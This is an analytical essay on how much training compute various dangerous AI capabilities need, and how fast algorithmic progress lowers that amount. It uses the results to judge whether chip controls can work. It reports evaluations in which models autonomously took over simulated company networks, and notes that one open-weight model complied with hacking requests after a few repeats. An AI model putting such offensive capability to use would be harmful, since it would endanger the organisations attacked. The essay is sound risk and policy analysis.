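| Ratio of training to a year of running | Training compute (FLOP) | Position, if U is 1e24 and F is 1e27 |
|---|---|---|
| 20, as for a person | 6e22 | Below U |
| 140,000, as for the language model above | 4e26 | Between U and F |
| 300 million, close to Karnofsky's figure | 1e30 | Above F |

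Nobody has a good explanation for why AI systems need so much more compute for training, relative to running, than brains do. One suggestion is that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but animals die long before that. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it explains most of the gap, because people's skills often stop improving after some years of practice, which would be odd if their brains could benefit from a million more. He thinks different algorithms simply need different amounts of compute. He also thinks the ratio of training compute to running compute may matter less than it seems to, because someone will eventually leak a trained model, which other people can then run or modify.

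### Whether someone would have found it already

If a simple method for building human-level AI existed, companies should have found it, because it would be worth a fortune and they have spent billions of dollars looking for better methods. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear long after they first became possible, though he names a few that did, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics with a $1 million prize, whose proof may be short but still hard to find. His best evidence is the cortex, which does things that no theory in neuroscience can yet reproduce.

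The cortex proves that some efficient method exists, but it is poor evidence that anyone is close to finding it. Neuroscience is an old field and has not found it yet. One commenter points out that people expect advanced AI soon mainly because language models have succeeded. If language models turn out to be a dead end, that reason disappears, and the search could take much longer than ten years. A second commenter replies that experiments using a human lifetime's worth of compute have only recently become affordable. The second commenter puts a lifetime at roughly 3e23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030, so researchers will soon be able to try many methods at this scale. Even so, the second commenter gives only about a 20% chance of human-level AI within ten years if current progress stalls.

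It is also possible that AI researchers have already found most of what the cortex does. Several alternatives to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, perform about as well but not much better. One critic takes this as a sign that all these designs share a limit and that most further gains come from scale. But the designs are also trained in the same basic way, so the limit could come from the training.

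Others expect language models to reach superintelligence before any rival method matters. Byrnes disagrees, but he accepts that he could be wrong and does not want to discourage people from preparing for that possibility. Language models can now finish tasks that take hours, which is evidence against the view that they are stuck. It does not refute his prediction, though, which is about projects that last for years. If language models do reach superintelligence first, they might discover the more efficient method themselves. Byrnes thinks the world would then face much the same danger as if people had discovered it.

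### Tiny models that solve puzzles

Two models from 2025 showed how much a very small network can do on certain reasoning puzzles. Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, built the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, whose design borrows from the brain's fast and slow processes. A researcher at Samsung in Montreal then simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model. Both improve a draft answer over many rounds instead of writing it out word by word. Their developers reported these scores:

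| | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tiny Recursive Model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 7 million |
| ARC-AGI-1 (coloured grids with a hidden rule) | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 5% | 8% |
| Very hard Sudokus | 55% | 75% |
| Large mazes | 75% | 85% |

On the grid puzzles, both beat several language models of the time that were thousands of times larger. Training the smaller one for these puzzles took four H100s about three days, or at most around 4e20 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is less than a hundredth of Byrnes's figure for a human lifetime.

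But these networks learn one kind of puzzle at a time. A variant of the Tiny Recursive Model raised the Sudoku score to 87% but solved none of the mazes. For the grid puzzles, the developers also trained the networks on many altered versions of the worked examples that come with each test puzzle. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 32% instead of 40% when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, tried it on puzzles that its developers had not seen. The foundation also found that the model's brain-inspired structure made little difference, since an ordinary transformer of the same size did almost as well with the same repeated drafting.

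The results therefore support the idea that large language models are a wasteful way to solve some problems. They are very weak evidence for a simple core of intelligence, because Byrnes has in mind one system that can teach itself any subject, and these networks cannot even go from solving Sudokus to solving mazes.

### How efficient the first version would be

Ryan Greenblatt argues in comments under Byrnes's essay that the first working version may need far more compute, even if a gaming card is eventually enough. He expects developers to have a crude form of the new method first and to make up for its flaws with more compute. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a far larger cluster would train a system that automates much of AI research. Developers could also get useful results earlier by combining the new method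 with imitation, for example by adding 1e26 FLOP of training on the best human data.

He also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimates from its results that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. Chess and Go programs both took many years to go from weak human play to champion level.

Byrnes replies that a method has to be nearly complete before it can do anything that language models cannot already do better. Until then, few people will notice it or pay to scale it up. He expects imitation to get in the way, because a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, and would learn less if she automatically repeated it. He also thinks that once researchers understand the brain in outline, about 100,000 existing papers will supply the details. In an addition from July 2026, he argues that the long series of efficiency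 gains in language models came from their reliance on data and compute, and so would not recur in a brain-like system.

Another objection is that the brain's method probably consists of many separate improvements, because natural selection works in small steps that each have to be useful. If there are 20, researchers might find a few, build something that is mediocre or needs a lot of compute, and spend years looking for the rest. This is plausible, but people don't have to find the improvements in the order evolution did. In a different order, the early ones may show no benefit until the last is found, just as a steam engine copied piece by piece may not move until it is complete.

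Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to the most extreme scenario, in which a team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gives about a 10% chance to a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research. The 3% depends on the jump being that fast and the small team getting there first, though, and a small cluster could still become sufficient a few years after a large one. Greenblatt's objections are far more about the order of events than about how much compute will eventually be needed.

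This difference in order could give governments several more years to act through chip controls. Suppose that the first version is a thousand times less efficient than a brain, an example Greenblatt uses, and that a human lifetime takes 3e23 FLOP. R would start at 3e26 FLOP, which only the largest developers can afford. If it then fell threefold a year, it would take about five years to reach a U of 1e24, and at tenfold a year about two and a half. During that time, governments would know what to look for. On Byrnes's account, R might already be below U when anyone first notices the method. One commenter warns that limits on large training runs could hasten its discovery, because companies that cannot build bigger models have more reason to look for better algorithms.

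## The compute behind particular dangerous capabilities

The estimates so far are for AI that could do most of what people do. Many dangers require less capable AI, and each has its own compute requirement, R. There is direct evidence for the narrower dangers because researchers can test existing models.

If a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, that capability needs at most the compute that went into the model. A failed test doesn't show that the capability needs more compute, since a better method might have succeeded with the same amount. We can put a number on the upper limit only if we know the model's compute, which the companies with the strongest models rarely publish. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reveal more about model size and the amount of training data, which helps in estimating compute. Open-weight models therefore provide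 the best upper limits, although they are not the most capable models.

### Cyberattacks by the strongest models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability partly with "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model attacks without human help. One range, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network built to contain a 32-step attack route that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

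AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December the two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Both models took control of their target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both Astra models devised techniques that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

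A real attack would be harder in several ways. The range had no human defenders, its systems lacked recent security updates, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. AISI still regards the result as a conservative estimate of what the models can do, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports, and a human guiding the model might achieve more. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework.

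This evidence does not set an upper limit on R, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of these models. Training them may have taken more than Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, but GPT-5 suggests that a stronger model does not necessarily need a larger training run.

### Open-weight models in the same tests

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models in July 2026. It concludes that the two models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

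The first part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, some suitable for a novice and others for someone with more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. The overall figure of four to seven months therefore understates how far V4-Pro lags on long attacks.

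Jack Clark suggests an explanation in his newsletter, Import AI (2026): open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he is not a neutral judge. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it fails to sustain a long plan.

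The formula 6 × active parameters × training tokens gives these estimates of pre-training compute:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5e24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0e24 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8e24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7e24 |

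The inputs for DeepSeek's models come from the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and those for Kimi K2 come from the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) by its developer, Moonshot AI. The token count for GLM-5.2 is less certain because it comes from a blog post by the software company Labellerr, *GLM-5.2 Just Beat GPT-5.5 at a Sixth of the Cost*, and is actually the figure for GLM-5, the model GLM-5.2 builds on.

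On these figures, matching the best closed models of February 2026 on short hacking tasks takes at most about 7e24 FLOP of pre-training, plus post-training. If post-training took as much compute as pre-training, the ceiling would be about 1.4e25 FLOP, which a thousand H100s at 40% utilisation could perform in about 13 months. This ceiling is 14 times the 1e24 FLOP used earlier as an example of what outsiders could manage. It also assumes access to equally good training data. If some of that data came from stronger models, a developer who could not use those models might need more compute.

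Using more compute when running a model can replace some of the compute used to train it. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, which took about a quarter of V4-Pro's pre-training compute, gets comparable results on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget. It still does worse than V4-Pro on the hardest tasks that require a model to act on its own, and a long cyberattack is more like those tasks than like the reasoning tasks.

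A later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, did better on The Last Ones when AISI tested it together with CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the range in one of ten attempts, and the most reliable closed models did so in six or seven. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the leading models did so in about 20 cases.

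K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, but its number of training tokens is unknown. If that number is between Kimi K2's and V4-Pro's, pre-training took 1e25 to 2e25 FLOP. Ryan Greenblatt guessed 1e27 FLOP for Mythos Preview. If both figures are right, K3, an open-weight model, repeated the feat about three months later with 50 to 100 times less compute. But K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, so the comparison exaggerates how quickly R fell.

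Counting only pre-training compute will become more misleading as developers use more compute for post-training. The later GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, a site that tracks the cost and speed of running models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Alexander Barry, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on hacking. Its advantage over GLM-5.2 must have come from what Z.ai did after pre-training, and how much compute that took is unknown.

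An attacker can also download these models instead of training one, and running them is cheap. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the two Claude Opus models. V4-Pro refused few requests, and it complied after AISI repeated them a few times. AISI therefore regards the lag of four to seven months as the time defenders have to prepare.

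### General models and biological weapons

The strongest models now do at least as well as human experts on written tests of biology and chemistry. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched AISI's baseline of PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. Known training runs from that time, such as Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8e25 FLOP, suggest that matching the experts took less than 1e26 FLOP.

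Open-weight models suggest a lower ceiling on the compute needed for scientific knowledge in general. *GLM-5* (2026), a paper from the model's developers, reports that GLM-5 scored 30.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, compared with 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5's pre-training took about 7e24 FLOP. The exam covers many subjects, so it is only indirect evidence about biology. AISI also warns against extending its comparison of open and closed models beyond hacking.

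Making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill, so a model that can answer the questions may still be unable to help someone make one. Developers therefore set their thresholds according to how much help a model gives and to whom. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that without safeguards the model could give significant help to groups that already have considerable resources, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

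The best evidence about novices is a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience on a set of practical tasks. Some could consult language models, while the others had only the internet. The main outcome, the share of people who completed the core tasks, did not differ significantly between the groups. It was about 5% with language models and 7% without.

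Because so few people succeeded in either group, a trial of this size could detect only a large effect. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but they may have helped a little. The trial also did not test the much stronger models of 2026. So there is an upper bound on R for expert-level answers, but not yet for decisive help to a novice.

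### Specialised biological models

Some biological models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and they take far less compute than the largest language models. AlphaFold took 1e20 FLOP to train, which one H100 at 40% utilisation could perform in about three days. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 1e24 FLOP. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The usual formula puts its training compute at about 2.2e24 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4.

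This difference explains why the US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Developers had to report those models if training used more than 1e23 operations, compared with 1e26 for other models. Pistillo and colleagues describe the order as setting the first compute threshold that a government put into effect.

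The order gave no reasons for the lower number, but some can be inferred. A biological model uses all its compute on one subject, so it could reach a dangerous level of skill there with much less compute than a general model, which spreads its compute over many subjects. A single threshold of 1e26 FLOP would also have exempted every biological model, since even Evo 2 is about 45 times below it. In 2023 only a few biological models had reached 1e23 FLOP, so the lower threshold applied to the largest ones and did not affect most research.

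A threshold of 1e23 operations is hard to enforce through chips. Many universities and small companies can get access to a hundred H100s, which could finish such a run in about a month. AlphaFold took only a thousandth of the threshold, so a model below it can still be very useful. A developer could also mix biological sequences with other data and argue that the model was not primarily biological. Pistillo and colleagues recommend treating any compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer examination, because training compute does not track every kind of risk.

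The help these models would give someone making a weapon is much less certain than the compute they take. A predicted structure or a designed sequence is useful mainly to people who already know what to do with it, and they still have to make and test it. Controlling data may also be more practical than controlling compute. Evo 2's training data, for example, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

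### Fraud and disinformation

Models that run on home hardware may already be good enough for some kinds of fraud and disinformation. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models. He averaged each model's scores on six tests, including tests of mathematics, reasoning and specialist knowledge, and tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

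Part of this fall may not reflect real ability, because developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests, as Puri acknowledges. A tenfold fall in size also doesn't mean a tenfold fall in R, because training compute depends on the number of tokens as well as parameters, and developers often train small models on more text to make up for their size.

Puri also simulated entire campaigns. He estimated how much text, audio or imagery was involved in past cases of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images. He then measured how much computation a V100, Nvidia's data-centre chip from 2017, needs to generate each kind of material. For each campaign, a single V100 or a high-end Apple computer would be enough for most of his range of estimates. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even his highest estimates.

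Those figures are for the compute used to run the models. Puri assumes that every model has fewer than 30 billion parameters, which implies a ceiling on training compute. If such a model learned from 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3.1 did, its training took at most 2.7e24 FLOP. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on the same amount of data would take about 6e23 FLOP. Puri cites an experiment in which open models of that size were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

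The main weakness is that the simulations measure how much material a campaign needs, not whether a small model can make it convincing. Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters could carry out these campaigns, though he expects them to be able to soon if they cannot already. He cites other experiments that give some support, in which people could identify images and speech from even smaller models only about 60% of the time, little better than guessing. A real campaign would also need accounts and an audience, which a model does not provide by generating more text.

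Chip controls can do little to stop AI-driven fraud and disinformation campaigns, even if Puri's estimates of the compute they need are ten times too low. He found that ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or transcribing telephone calls takes more compute than any of the campaigns he considered, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the ordinary work. But most fraud and disinformation is far from catastrophic, so the failure of chip controls here is little evidence of whether they could prevent something worse.

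### AI research

Automated AI research is the most important case for chip controls because it would also lower R for the other dangers. The strongest closed models already do parts of their developers' research, but their training compute is unknown apart from guesses such as Greenblatt's.

Open-weight models put an upper limit on the compute needed for one small part of AI development. *RSI-Prime* (2026) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 as an agent, carrying out a long task on its own with software tools. The agent had ten hours to train a small language model with 4 billion parameters for each of six benchmarks. Over three attempts, the models it trained averaged 84% on school-level mathematics problems and 79% on short programming tasks, but only 14% on competition mathematics and 29% on hard four-choice science questions, where guessing would give 25%.

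The results also varied, with the three attempts scoring 26, 37 and 53 on a writing benchmark. The small model had some of these skills before the agent began, so the scores do not show how much the agent contributed. Still, a model with about 7e24 FLOP of pre-training, plus an unknown amount of post-training, could manage a complete training project without help.

The project had a clear goal and a score to improve, and developers have published many methods for this kind of training. Feedback is much slower and less reliable when the task is to choose a promising question or invent a better architecture. No model has done most of an AI researcher's job in a public test, so there is no ceiling on R for that capability.

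### The dangers compared

The compute figures below are ceilings only where a tested model has the capability. Those for language models leave out post-training.

| Danger | Evidence | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised biological design | Useful models exist, but how much they would help with a weapon is unclear | 1e20 for AlphaFold, 2.2e24 for Evo 2 |
| Fraud and disinformation | Simulated campaigns fit on ten V100s, if models under 30 billion parameters are convincing enough | At most about 3e24, assuming 15 trillion tokens |
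| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 matches the best closed models of February 2026 | At most about 7e24 |
| Training a small language model unaided | GLM-5.3 completes the task, with uneven results | At most about 7e24 |
| Taking over a small, weakly defended network | Kimi K3 succeeds in one attempt out of ten | At most about 1e25 to 2e25, assuming 15.5 to 33 trillion tokens |
| Expert-level answers in biology and chemistry | Models have matched PhD-level experts since 2024 | Probably less than 1e26 |
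| Taking over a well-secured network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeed in every completed run, without human defenders | Unpublished |
| Decisive help for a novice making a biological weapon | A trial with models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on laboratory work | Unknown |
| Automating most AI research | No public demonstration | Unknown |

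## How fast better algorithms lower the compute needed

All these ceilings will fall as people find better algorithms and data. The best-known estimates of the rate range from about a factor of 3 to about a factor of 60 per year.

### Effective compute

Researchers express an improvement in method as a saving in compute. If a new method reaches the same capability with a quarter of the training compute, a run of 1e25 FLOP is worth as much as 4e25 FLOP was before. The larger number is the run's effective compute:

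effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Here the efficiency is 4. The word "algorithmic" is loose, because the saving may come from better data as well as better algorithms.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured such a saving for image recognition. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. If an earlier model used C1 FLOP and a later one matches it after t years with C2 FLOP, the yearly factor is

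a = (C1 / C2)^(1/t)

which gives 44^(1/7), or about 1.7 times a year.

Comparisons of language models can imply much faster progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on benchmarks. A tenfold saving in 7.5 months is equivalent to about a 40-fold saving per year (10^(12/7.5)). But the newer model writes so many more tokens per answer that it costs more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

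Comparing just two models can also give a badly misleading rate of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. As Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), progress at that rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Researchers therefore fit trends to many models at once.

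### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The threefold rate used in the calculations so far comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023, each measuring how well a model predicts the text in one of two standard collections. They fitted a scaling law in which the compute needed for a given performance can fall over time, and estimated that this compute halved about every 8 months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year.

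This estimate covers only pre-training. It also assumes that all developers at a given date are equally efficient, which is false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argues that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

Predicting text is only a rough guide to capability, and models soon master any single benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. They related it to compute with the formula

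capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of one generation share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

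e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

a year. The weak point is k, which they estimated from only twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, because a lower k means that compute explains less of the progress and algorithms must explain more. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50.

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have proposed an international ban on the largest training runs. He used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025, tracking the least compute any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to scores with more data was about 60. The factors for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000, so neither summary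 is precise. Scher's own overall estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

A commenter suspected that the result was high because the developers of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had used compute wastefully. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still thought the method overstated progress, but agreed that 3 was too low for models catching up with earlier ones. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to reach one particular score, and the commenter forecast a fall of about 13-fold.

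Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Ho gave a best guess that better algorithms, including post-training, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Other estimates are lower. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, which suggests a factor of 2 to 5 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about 4 by Amodei and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling price of running open models.

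The last column applies the main estimates to the earlier example, in which R starts at 1e27 FLOP and U stays at 1e24:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Years until R reaches U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Leading models, mostly pre-training | 6 times | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI (2026) | All training, an informal guess | 10 times | 3.0 |
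| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 2.5 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60 times | 1.7 |

### Catching up with a known result

Scher distinguishes two kinds of progress. Frontier progress is the extra capability that better algorithms give to the most advanced models. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to repeat something a model has already done.

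Catch-up is likely to be faster because later developers know that the result is possible, may know how the first developer achieved it, and can train on the first model's outputs, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main 2025 estimate because the figures for such models omit the compute that went into the larger model. Scher includes them because developers catching up will normally have stronger models to learn from.

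Frontier progress matters for chip controls until someone builds the first dangerous system, because it affects how soon R falls to F. After that, the catch-up rate determines how long R takes to fall to U. The critical period that Heim and Pilz describe could therefore last two or three years instead of six, even if the first dangerous system takes a long time to arrive.

However, some of this speed comes from distillation, which requires access to the first system's outputs. Scher notes that companies can refuse access, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude. If the first developer of a dangerous system kept it secret, outsiders would probably catch up more slowly than his data suggest.

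The estimated rate also depends on the choice of test. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu show that an estimate for image recognition can vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. Early models can reach an easy target with a modest increase in compute, so later methods seem to save little. Scher's index is biased towards faster progress because it includes tasks such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Developers also tune newer models to popular benchmarks, so the compute needed for a dangerous skill that no benchmark measures may fall more slowly.

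### How much of the gain comes from data

If algorithms had become 10 times more efficient each year, they would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models have fairly similar designs. Better data may explain much of the gain. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they select and rewrite text, generate more with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data.

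Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. He sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, for example through new network designs and reinforcement learning. But he thinks reinforcement learning started to work partly because better data had produced models good enough to earn some reward on their first attempts.

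Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of newer data and newer training recipes separately. They chose a public recipe and a public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations, with up to 1e19 FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest size, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe 3.7-fold.

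Together, the newest data and recipe reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Over six years that is about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold that the two separate gains would give if they multiplied. The yearly rate is also only slightly faster than the 1.4 times a year at which the earlier examples assumed computing gets cheaper. Patel and Han say their rate is below a factor of 3 a year because they left out text generated by other models and newly collected expert data, their tests were easy, and many improvements help only in larger runs.

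Outsiders can download public data as easily as anyone else, so they benefit fully from this part of the progress. Better data selection may help them more than it helps large companies, because their models are smaller and have less room for useless text. But most of the collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve a fixed archive.

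### Gains that appear only at large scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent advances, which save a similar fraction of compute at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which give most of their benefit only in large runs. It estimates the savings from published papers and checks some of these estimates by training networks with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the table, a gain of 2 means a network reached the same loss with half the compute, and a gain below 1 means the technique made training less efficient. "Attention" is the operation by which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones.

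| Advance | Type | Gain from published papers | Measured, 50 million parameters | Measured, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps numbers inside the network at a steady size) | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the positions of tokens) | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (moves less data in the chip's memory) | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
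| These three together | Independent | not given | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (needs less memory when the model runs) | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (relates each token to only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |

The published gains support the idea that the biggest advances depend on scale, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it. The two networks differ in size by only about a factor of two, and the combined gain from the compute-independent techniques almost halved between them, even though a compute-independent gain should be similar in both. The figures for multi-query and sparse attention in the larger network are also puzzling. Both versions ended with a lower loss than the unmodified network, which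 should give a gain of at least 1 by Sanderson and colleagues' definition.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), from the MIT group that wrote *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, provide stronger evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of those years on small networks and found a combined gain of only 7.9 times. Adding published estimates for innovations they could not test raised the gain to about 76 times.

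They then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. They trained both at several sizes and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. Suppose that, above the floor, the old network's loss is proportional to C^(−p) and the new network's to C^(−q). The compute saved by switching is then

gain = constant × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If p is 80% of q, the gain grows 2.5-fold with every hundredfold increase in compute.

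In their experiments, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, the total gain is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Replacing the LSTM with the transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain in efficiency, the better balance of data and parameters found in the Chinchilla experiments for 3.7-fold, and all other improvements for 2.6-fold. Together, these gains amount to 2.1-fold a year. At 1e16 FLOP, the gain from better algorithms over about a decade might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain attributed to better hardware.

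Measured algorithmic progress can continue even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains larger mixture-of-experts transformers every year. The developer's efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

These totals depend on extrapolating the LSTM's results by about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the exponents would change them a lot. The experiments also exclude post-training. Ho adds that models improved during the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

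The result offers less protection against outsiders than it first seems to, because "small" here means very small amounts of compute. One H100 can perform 1e16 FLOP in under half a minute, and an RTX 4090 can perform about 1e21 in a year. An outsider with 1e24 FLOP has nearly 80 times the compute used to train the typical notable model of 2023, and so already gets the transformer's large advantage. Scale would hold such outsiders back only if future advances need far larger training runs to be useful. That is possible, since reinforcement learning for reasoning would probably have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2.

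R may also not fall at a steady rate, because scale-dependent advances save the most on capabilities that need the most compute. R could fall quickly from 1e27 FLOP and then more slowly as it approached the amount small clusters can supply, so the margin might last longer than it would if R fell by the same factor every year.

### Whether limits on compute slow the research

Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a cap might also slow the fall in R. Peter Barnett, a colleague of Scher's at MIRI, examined this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He then used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

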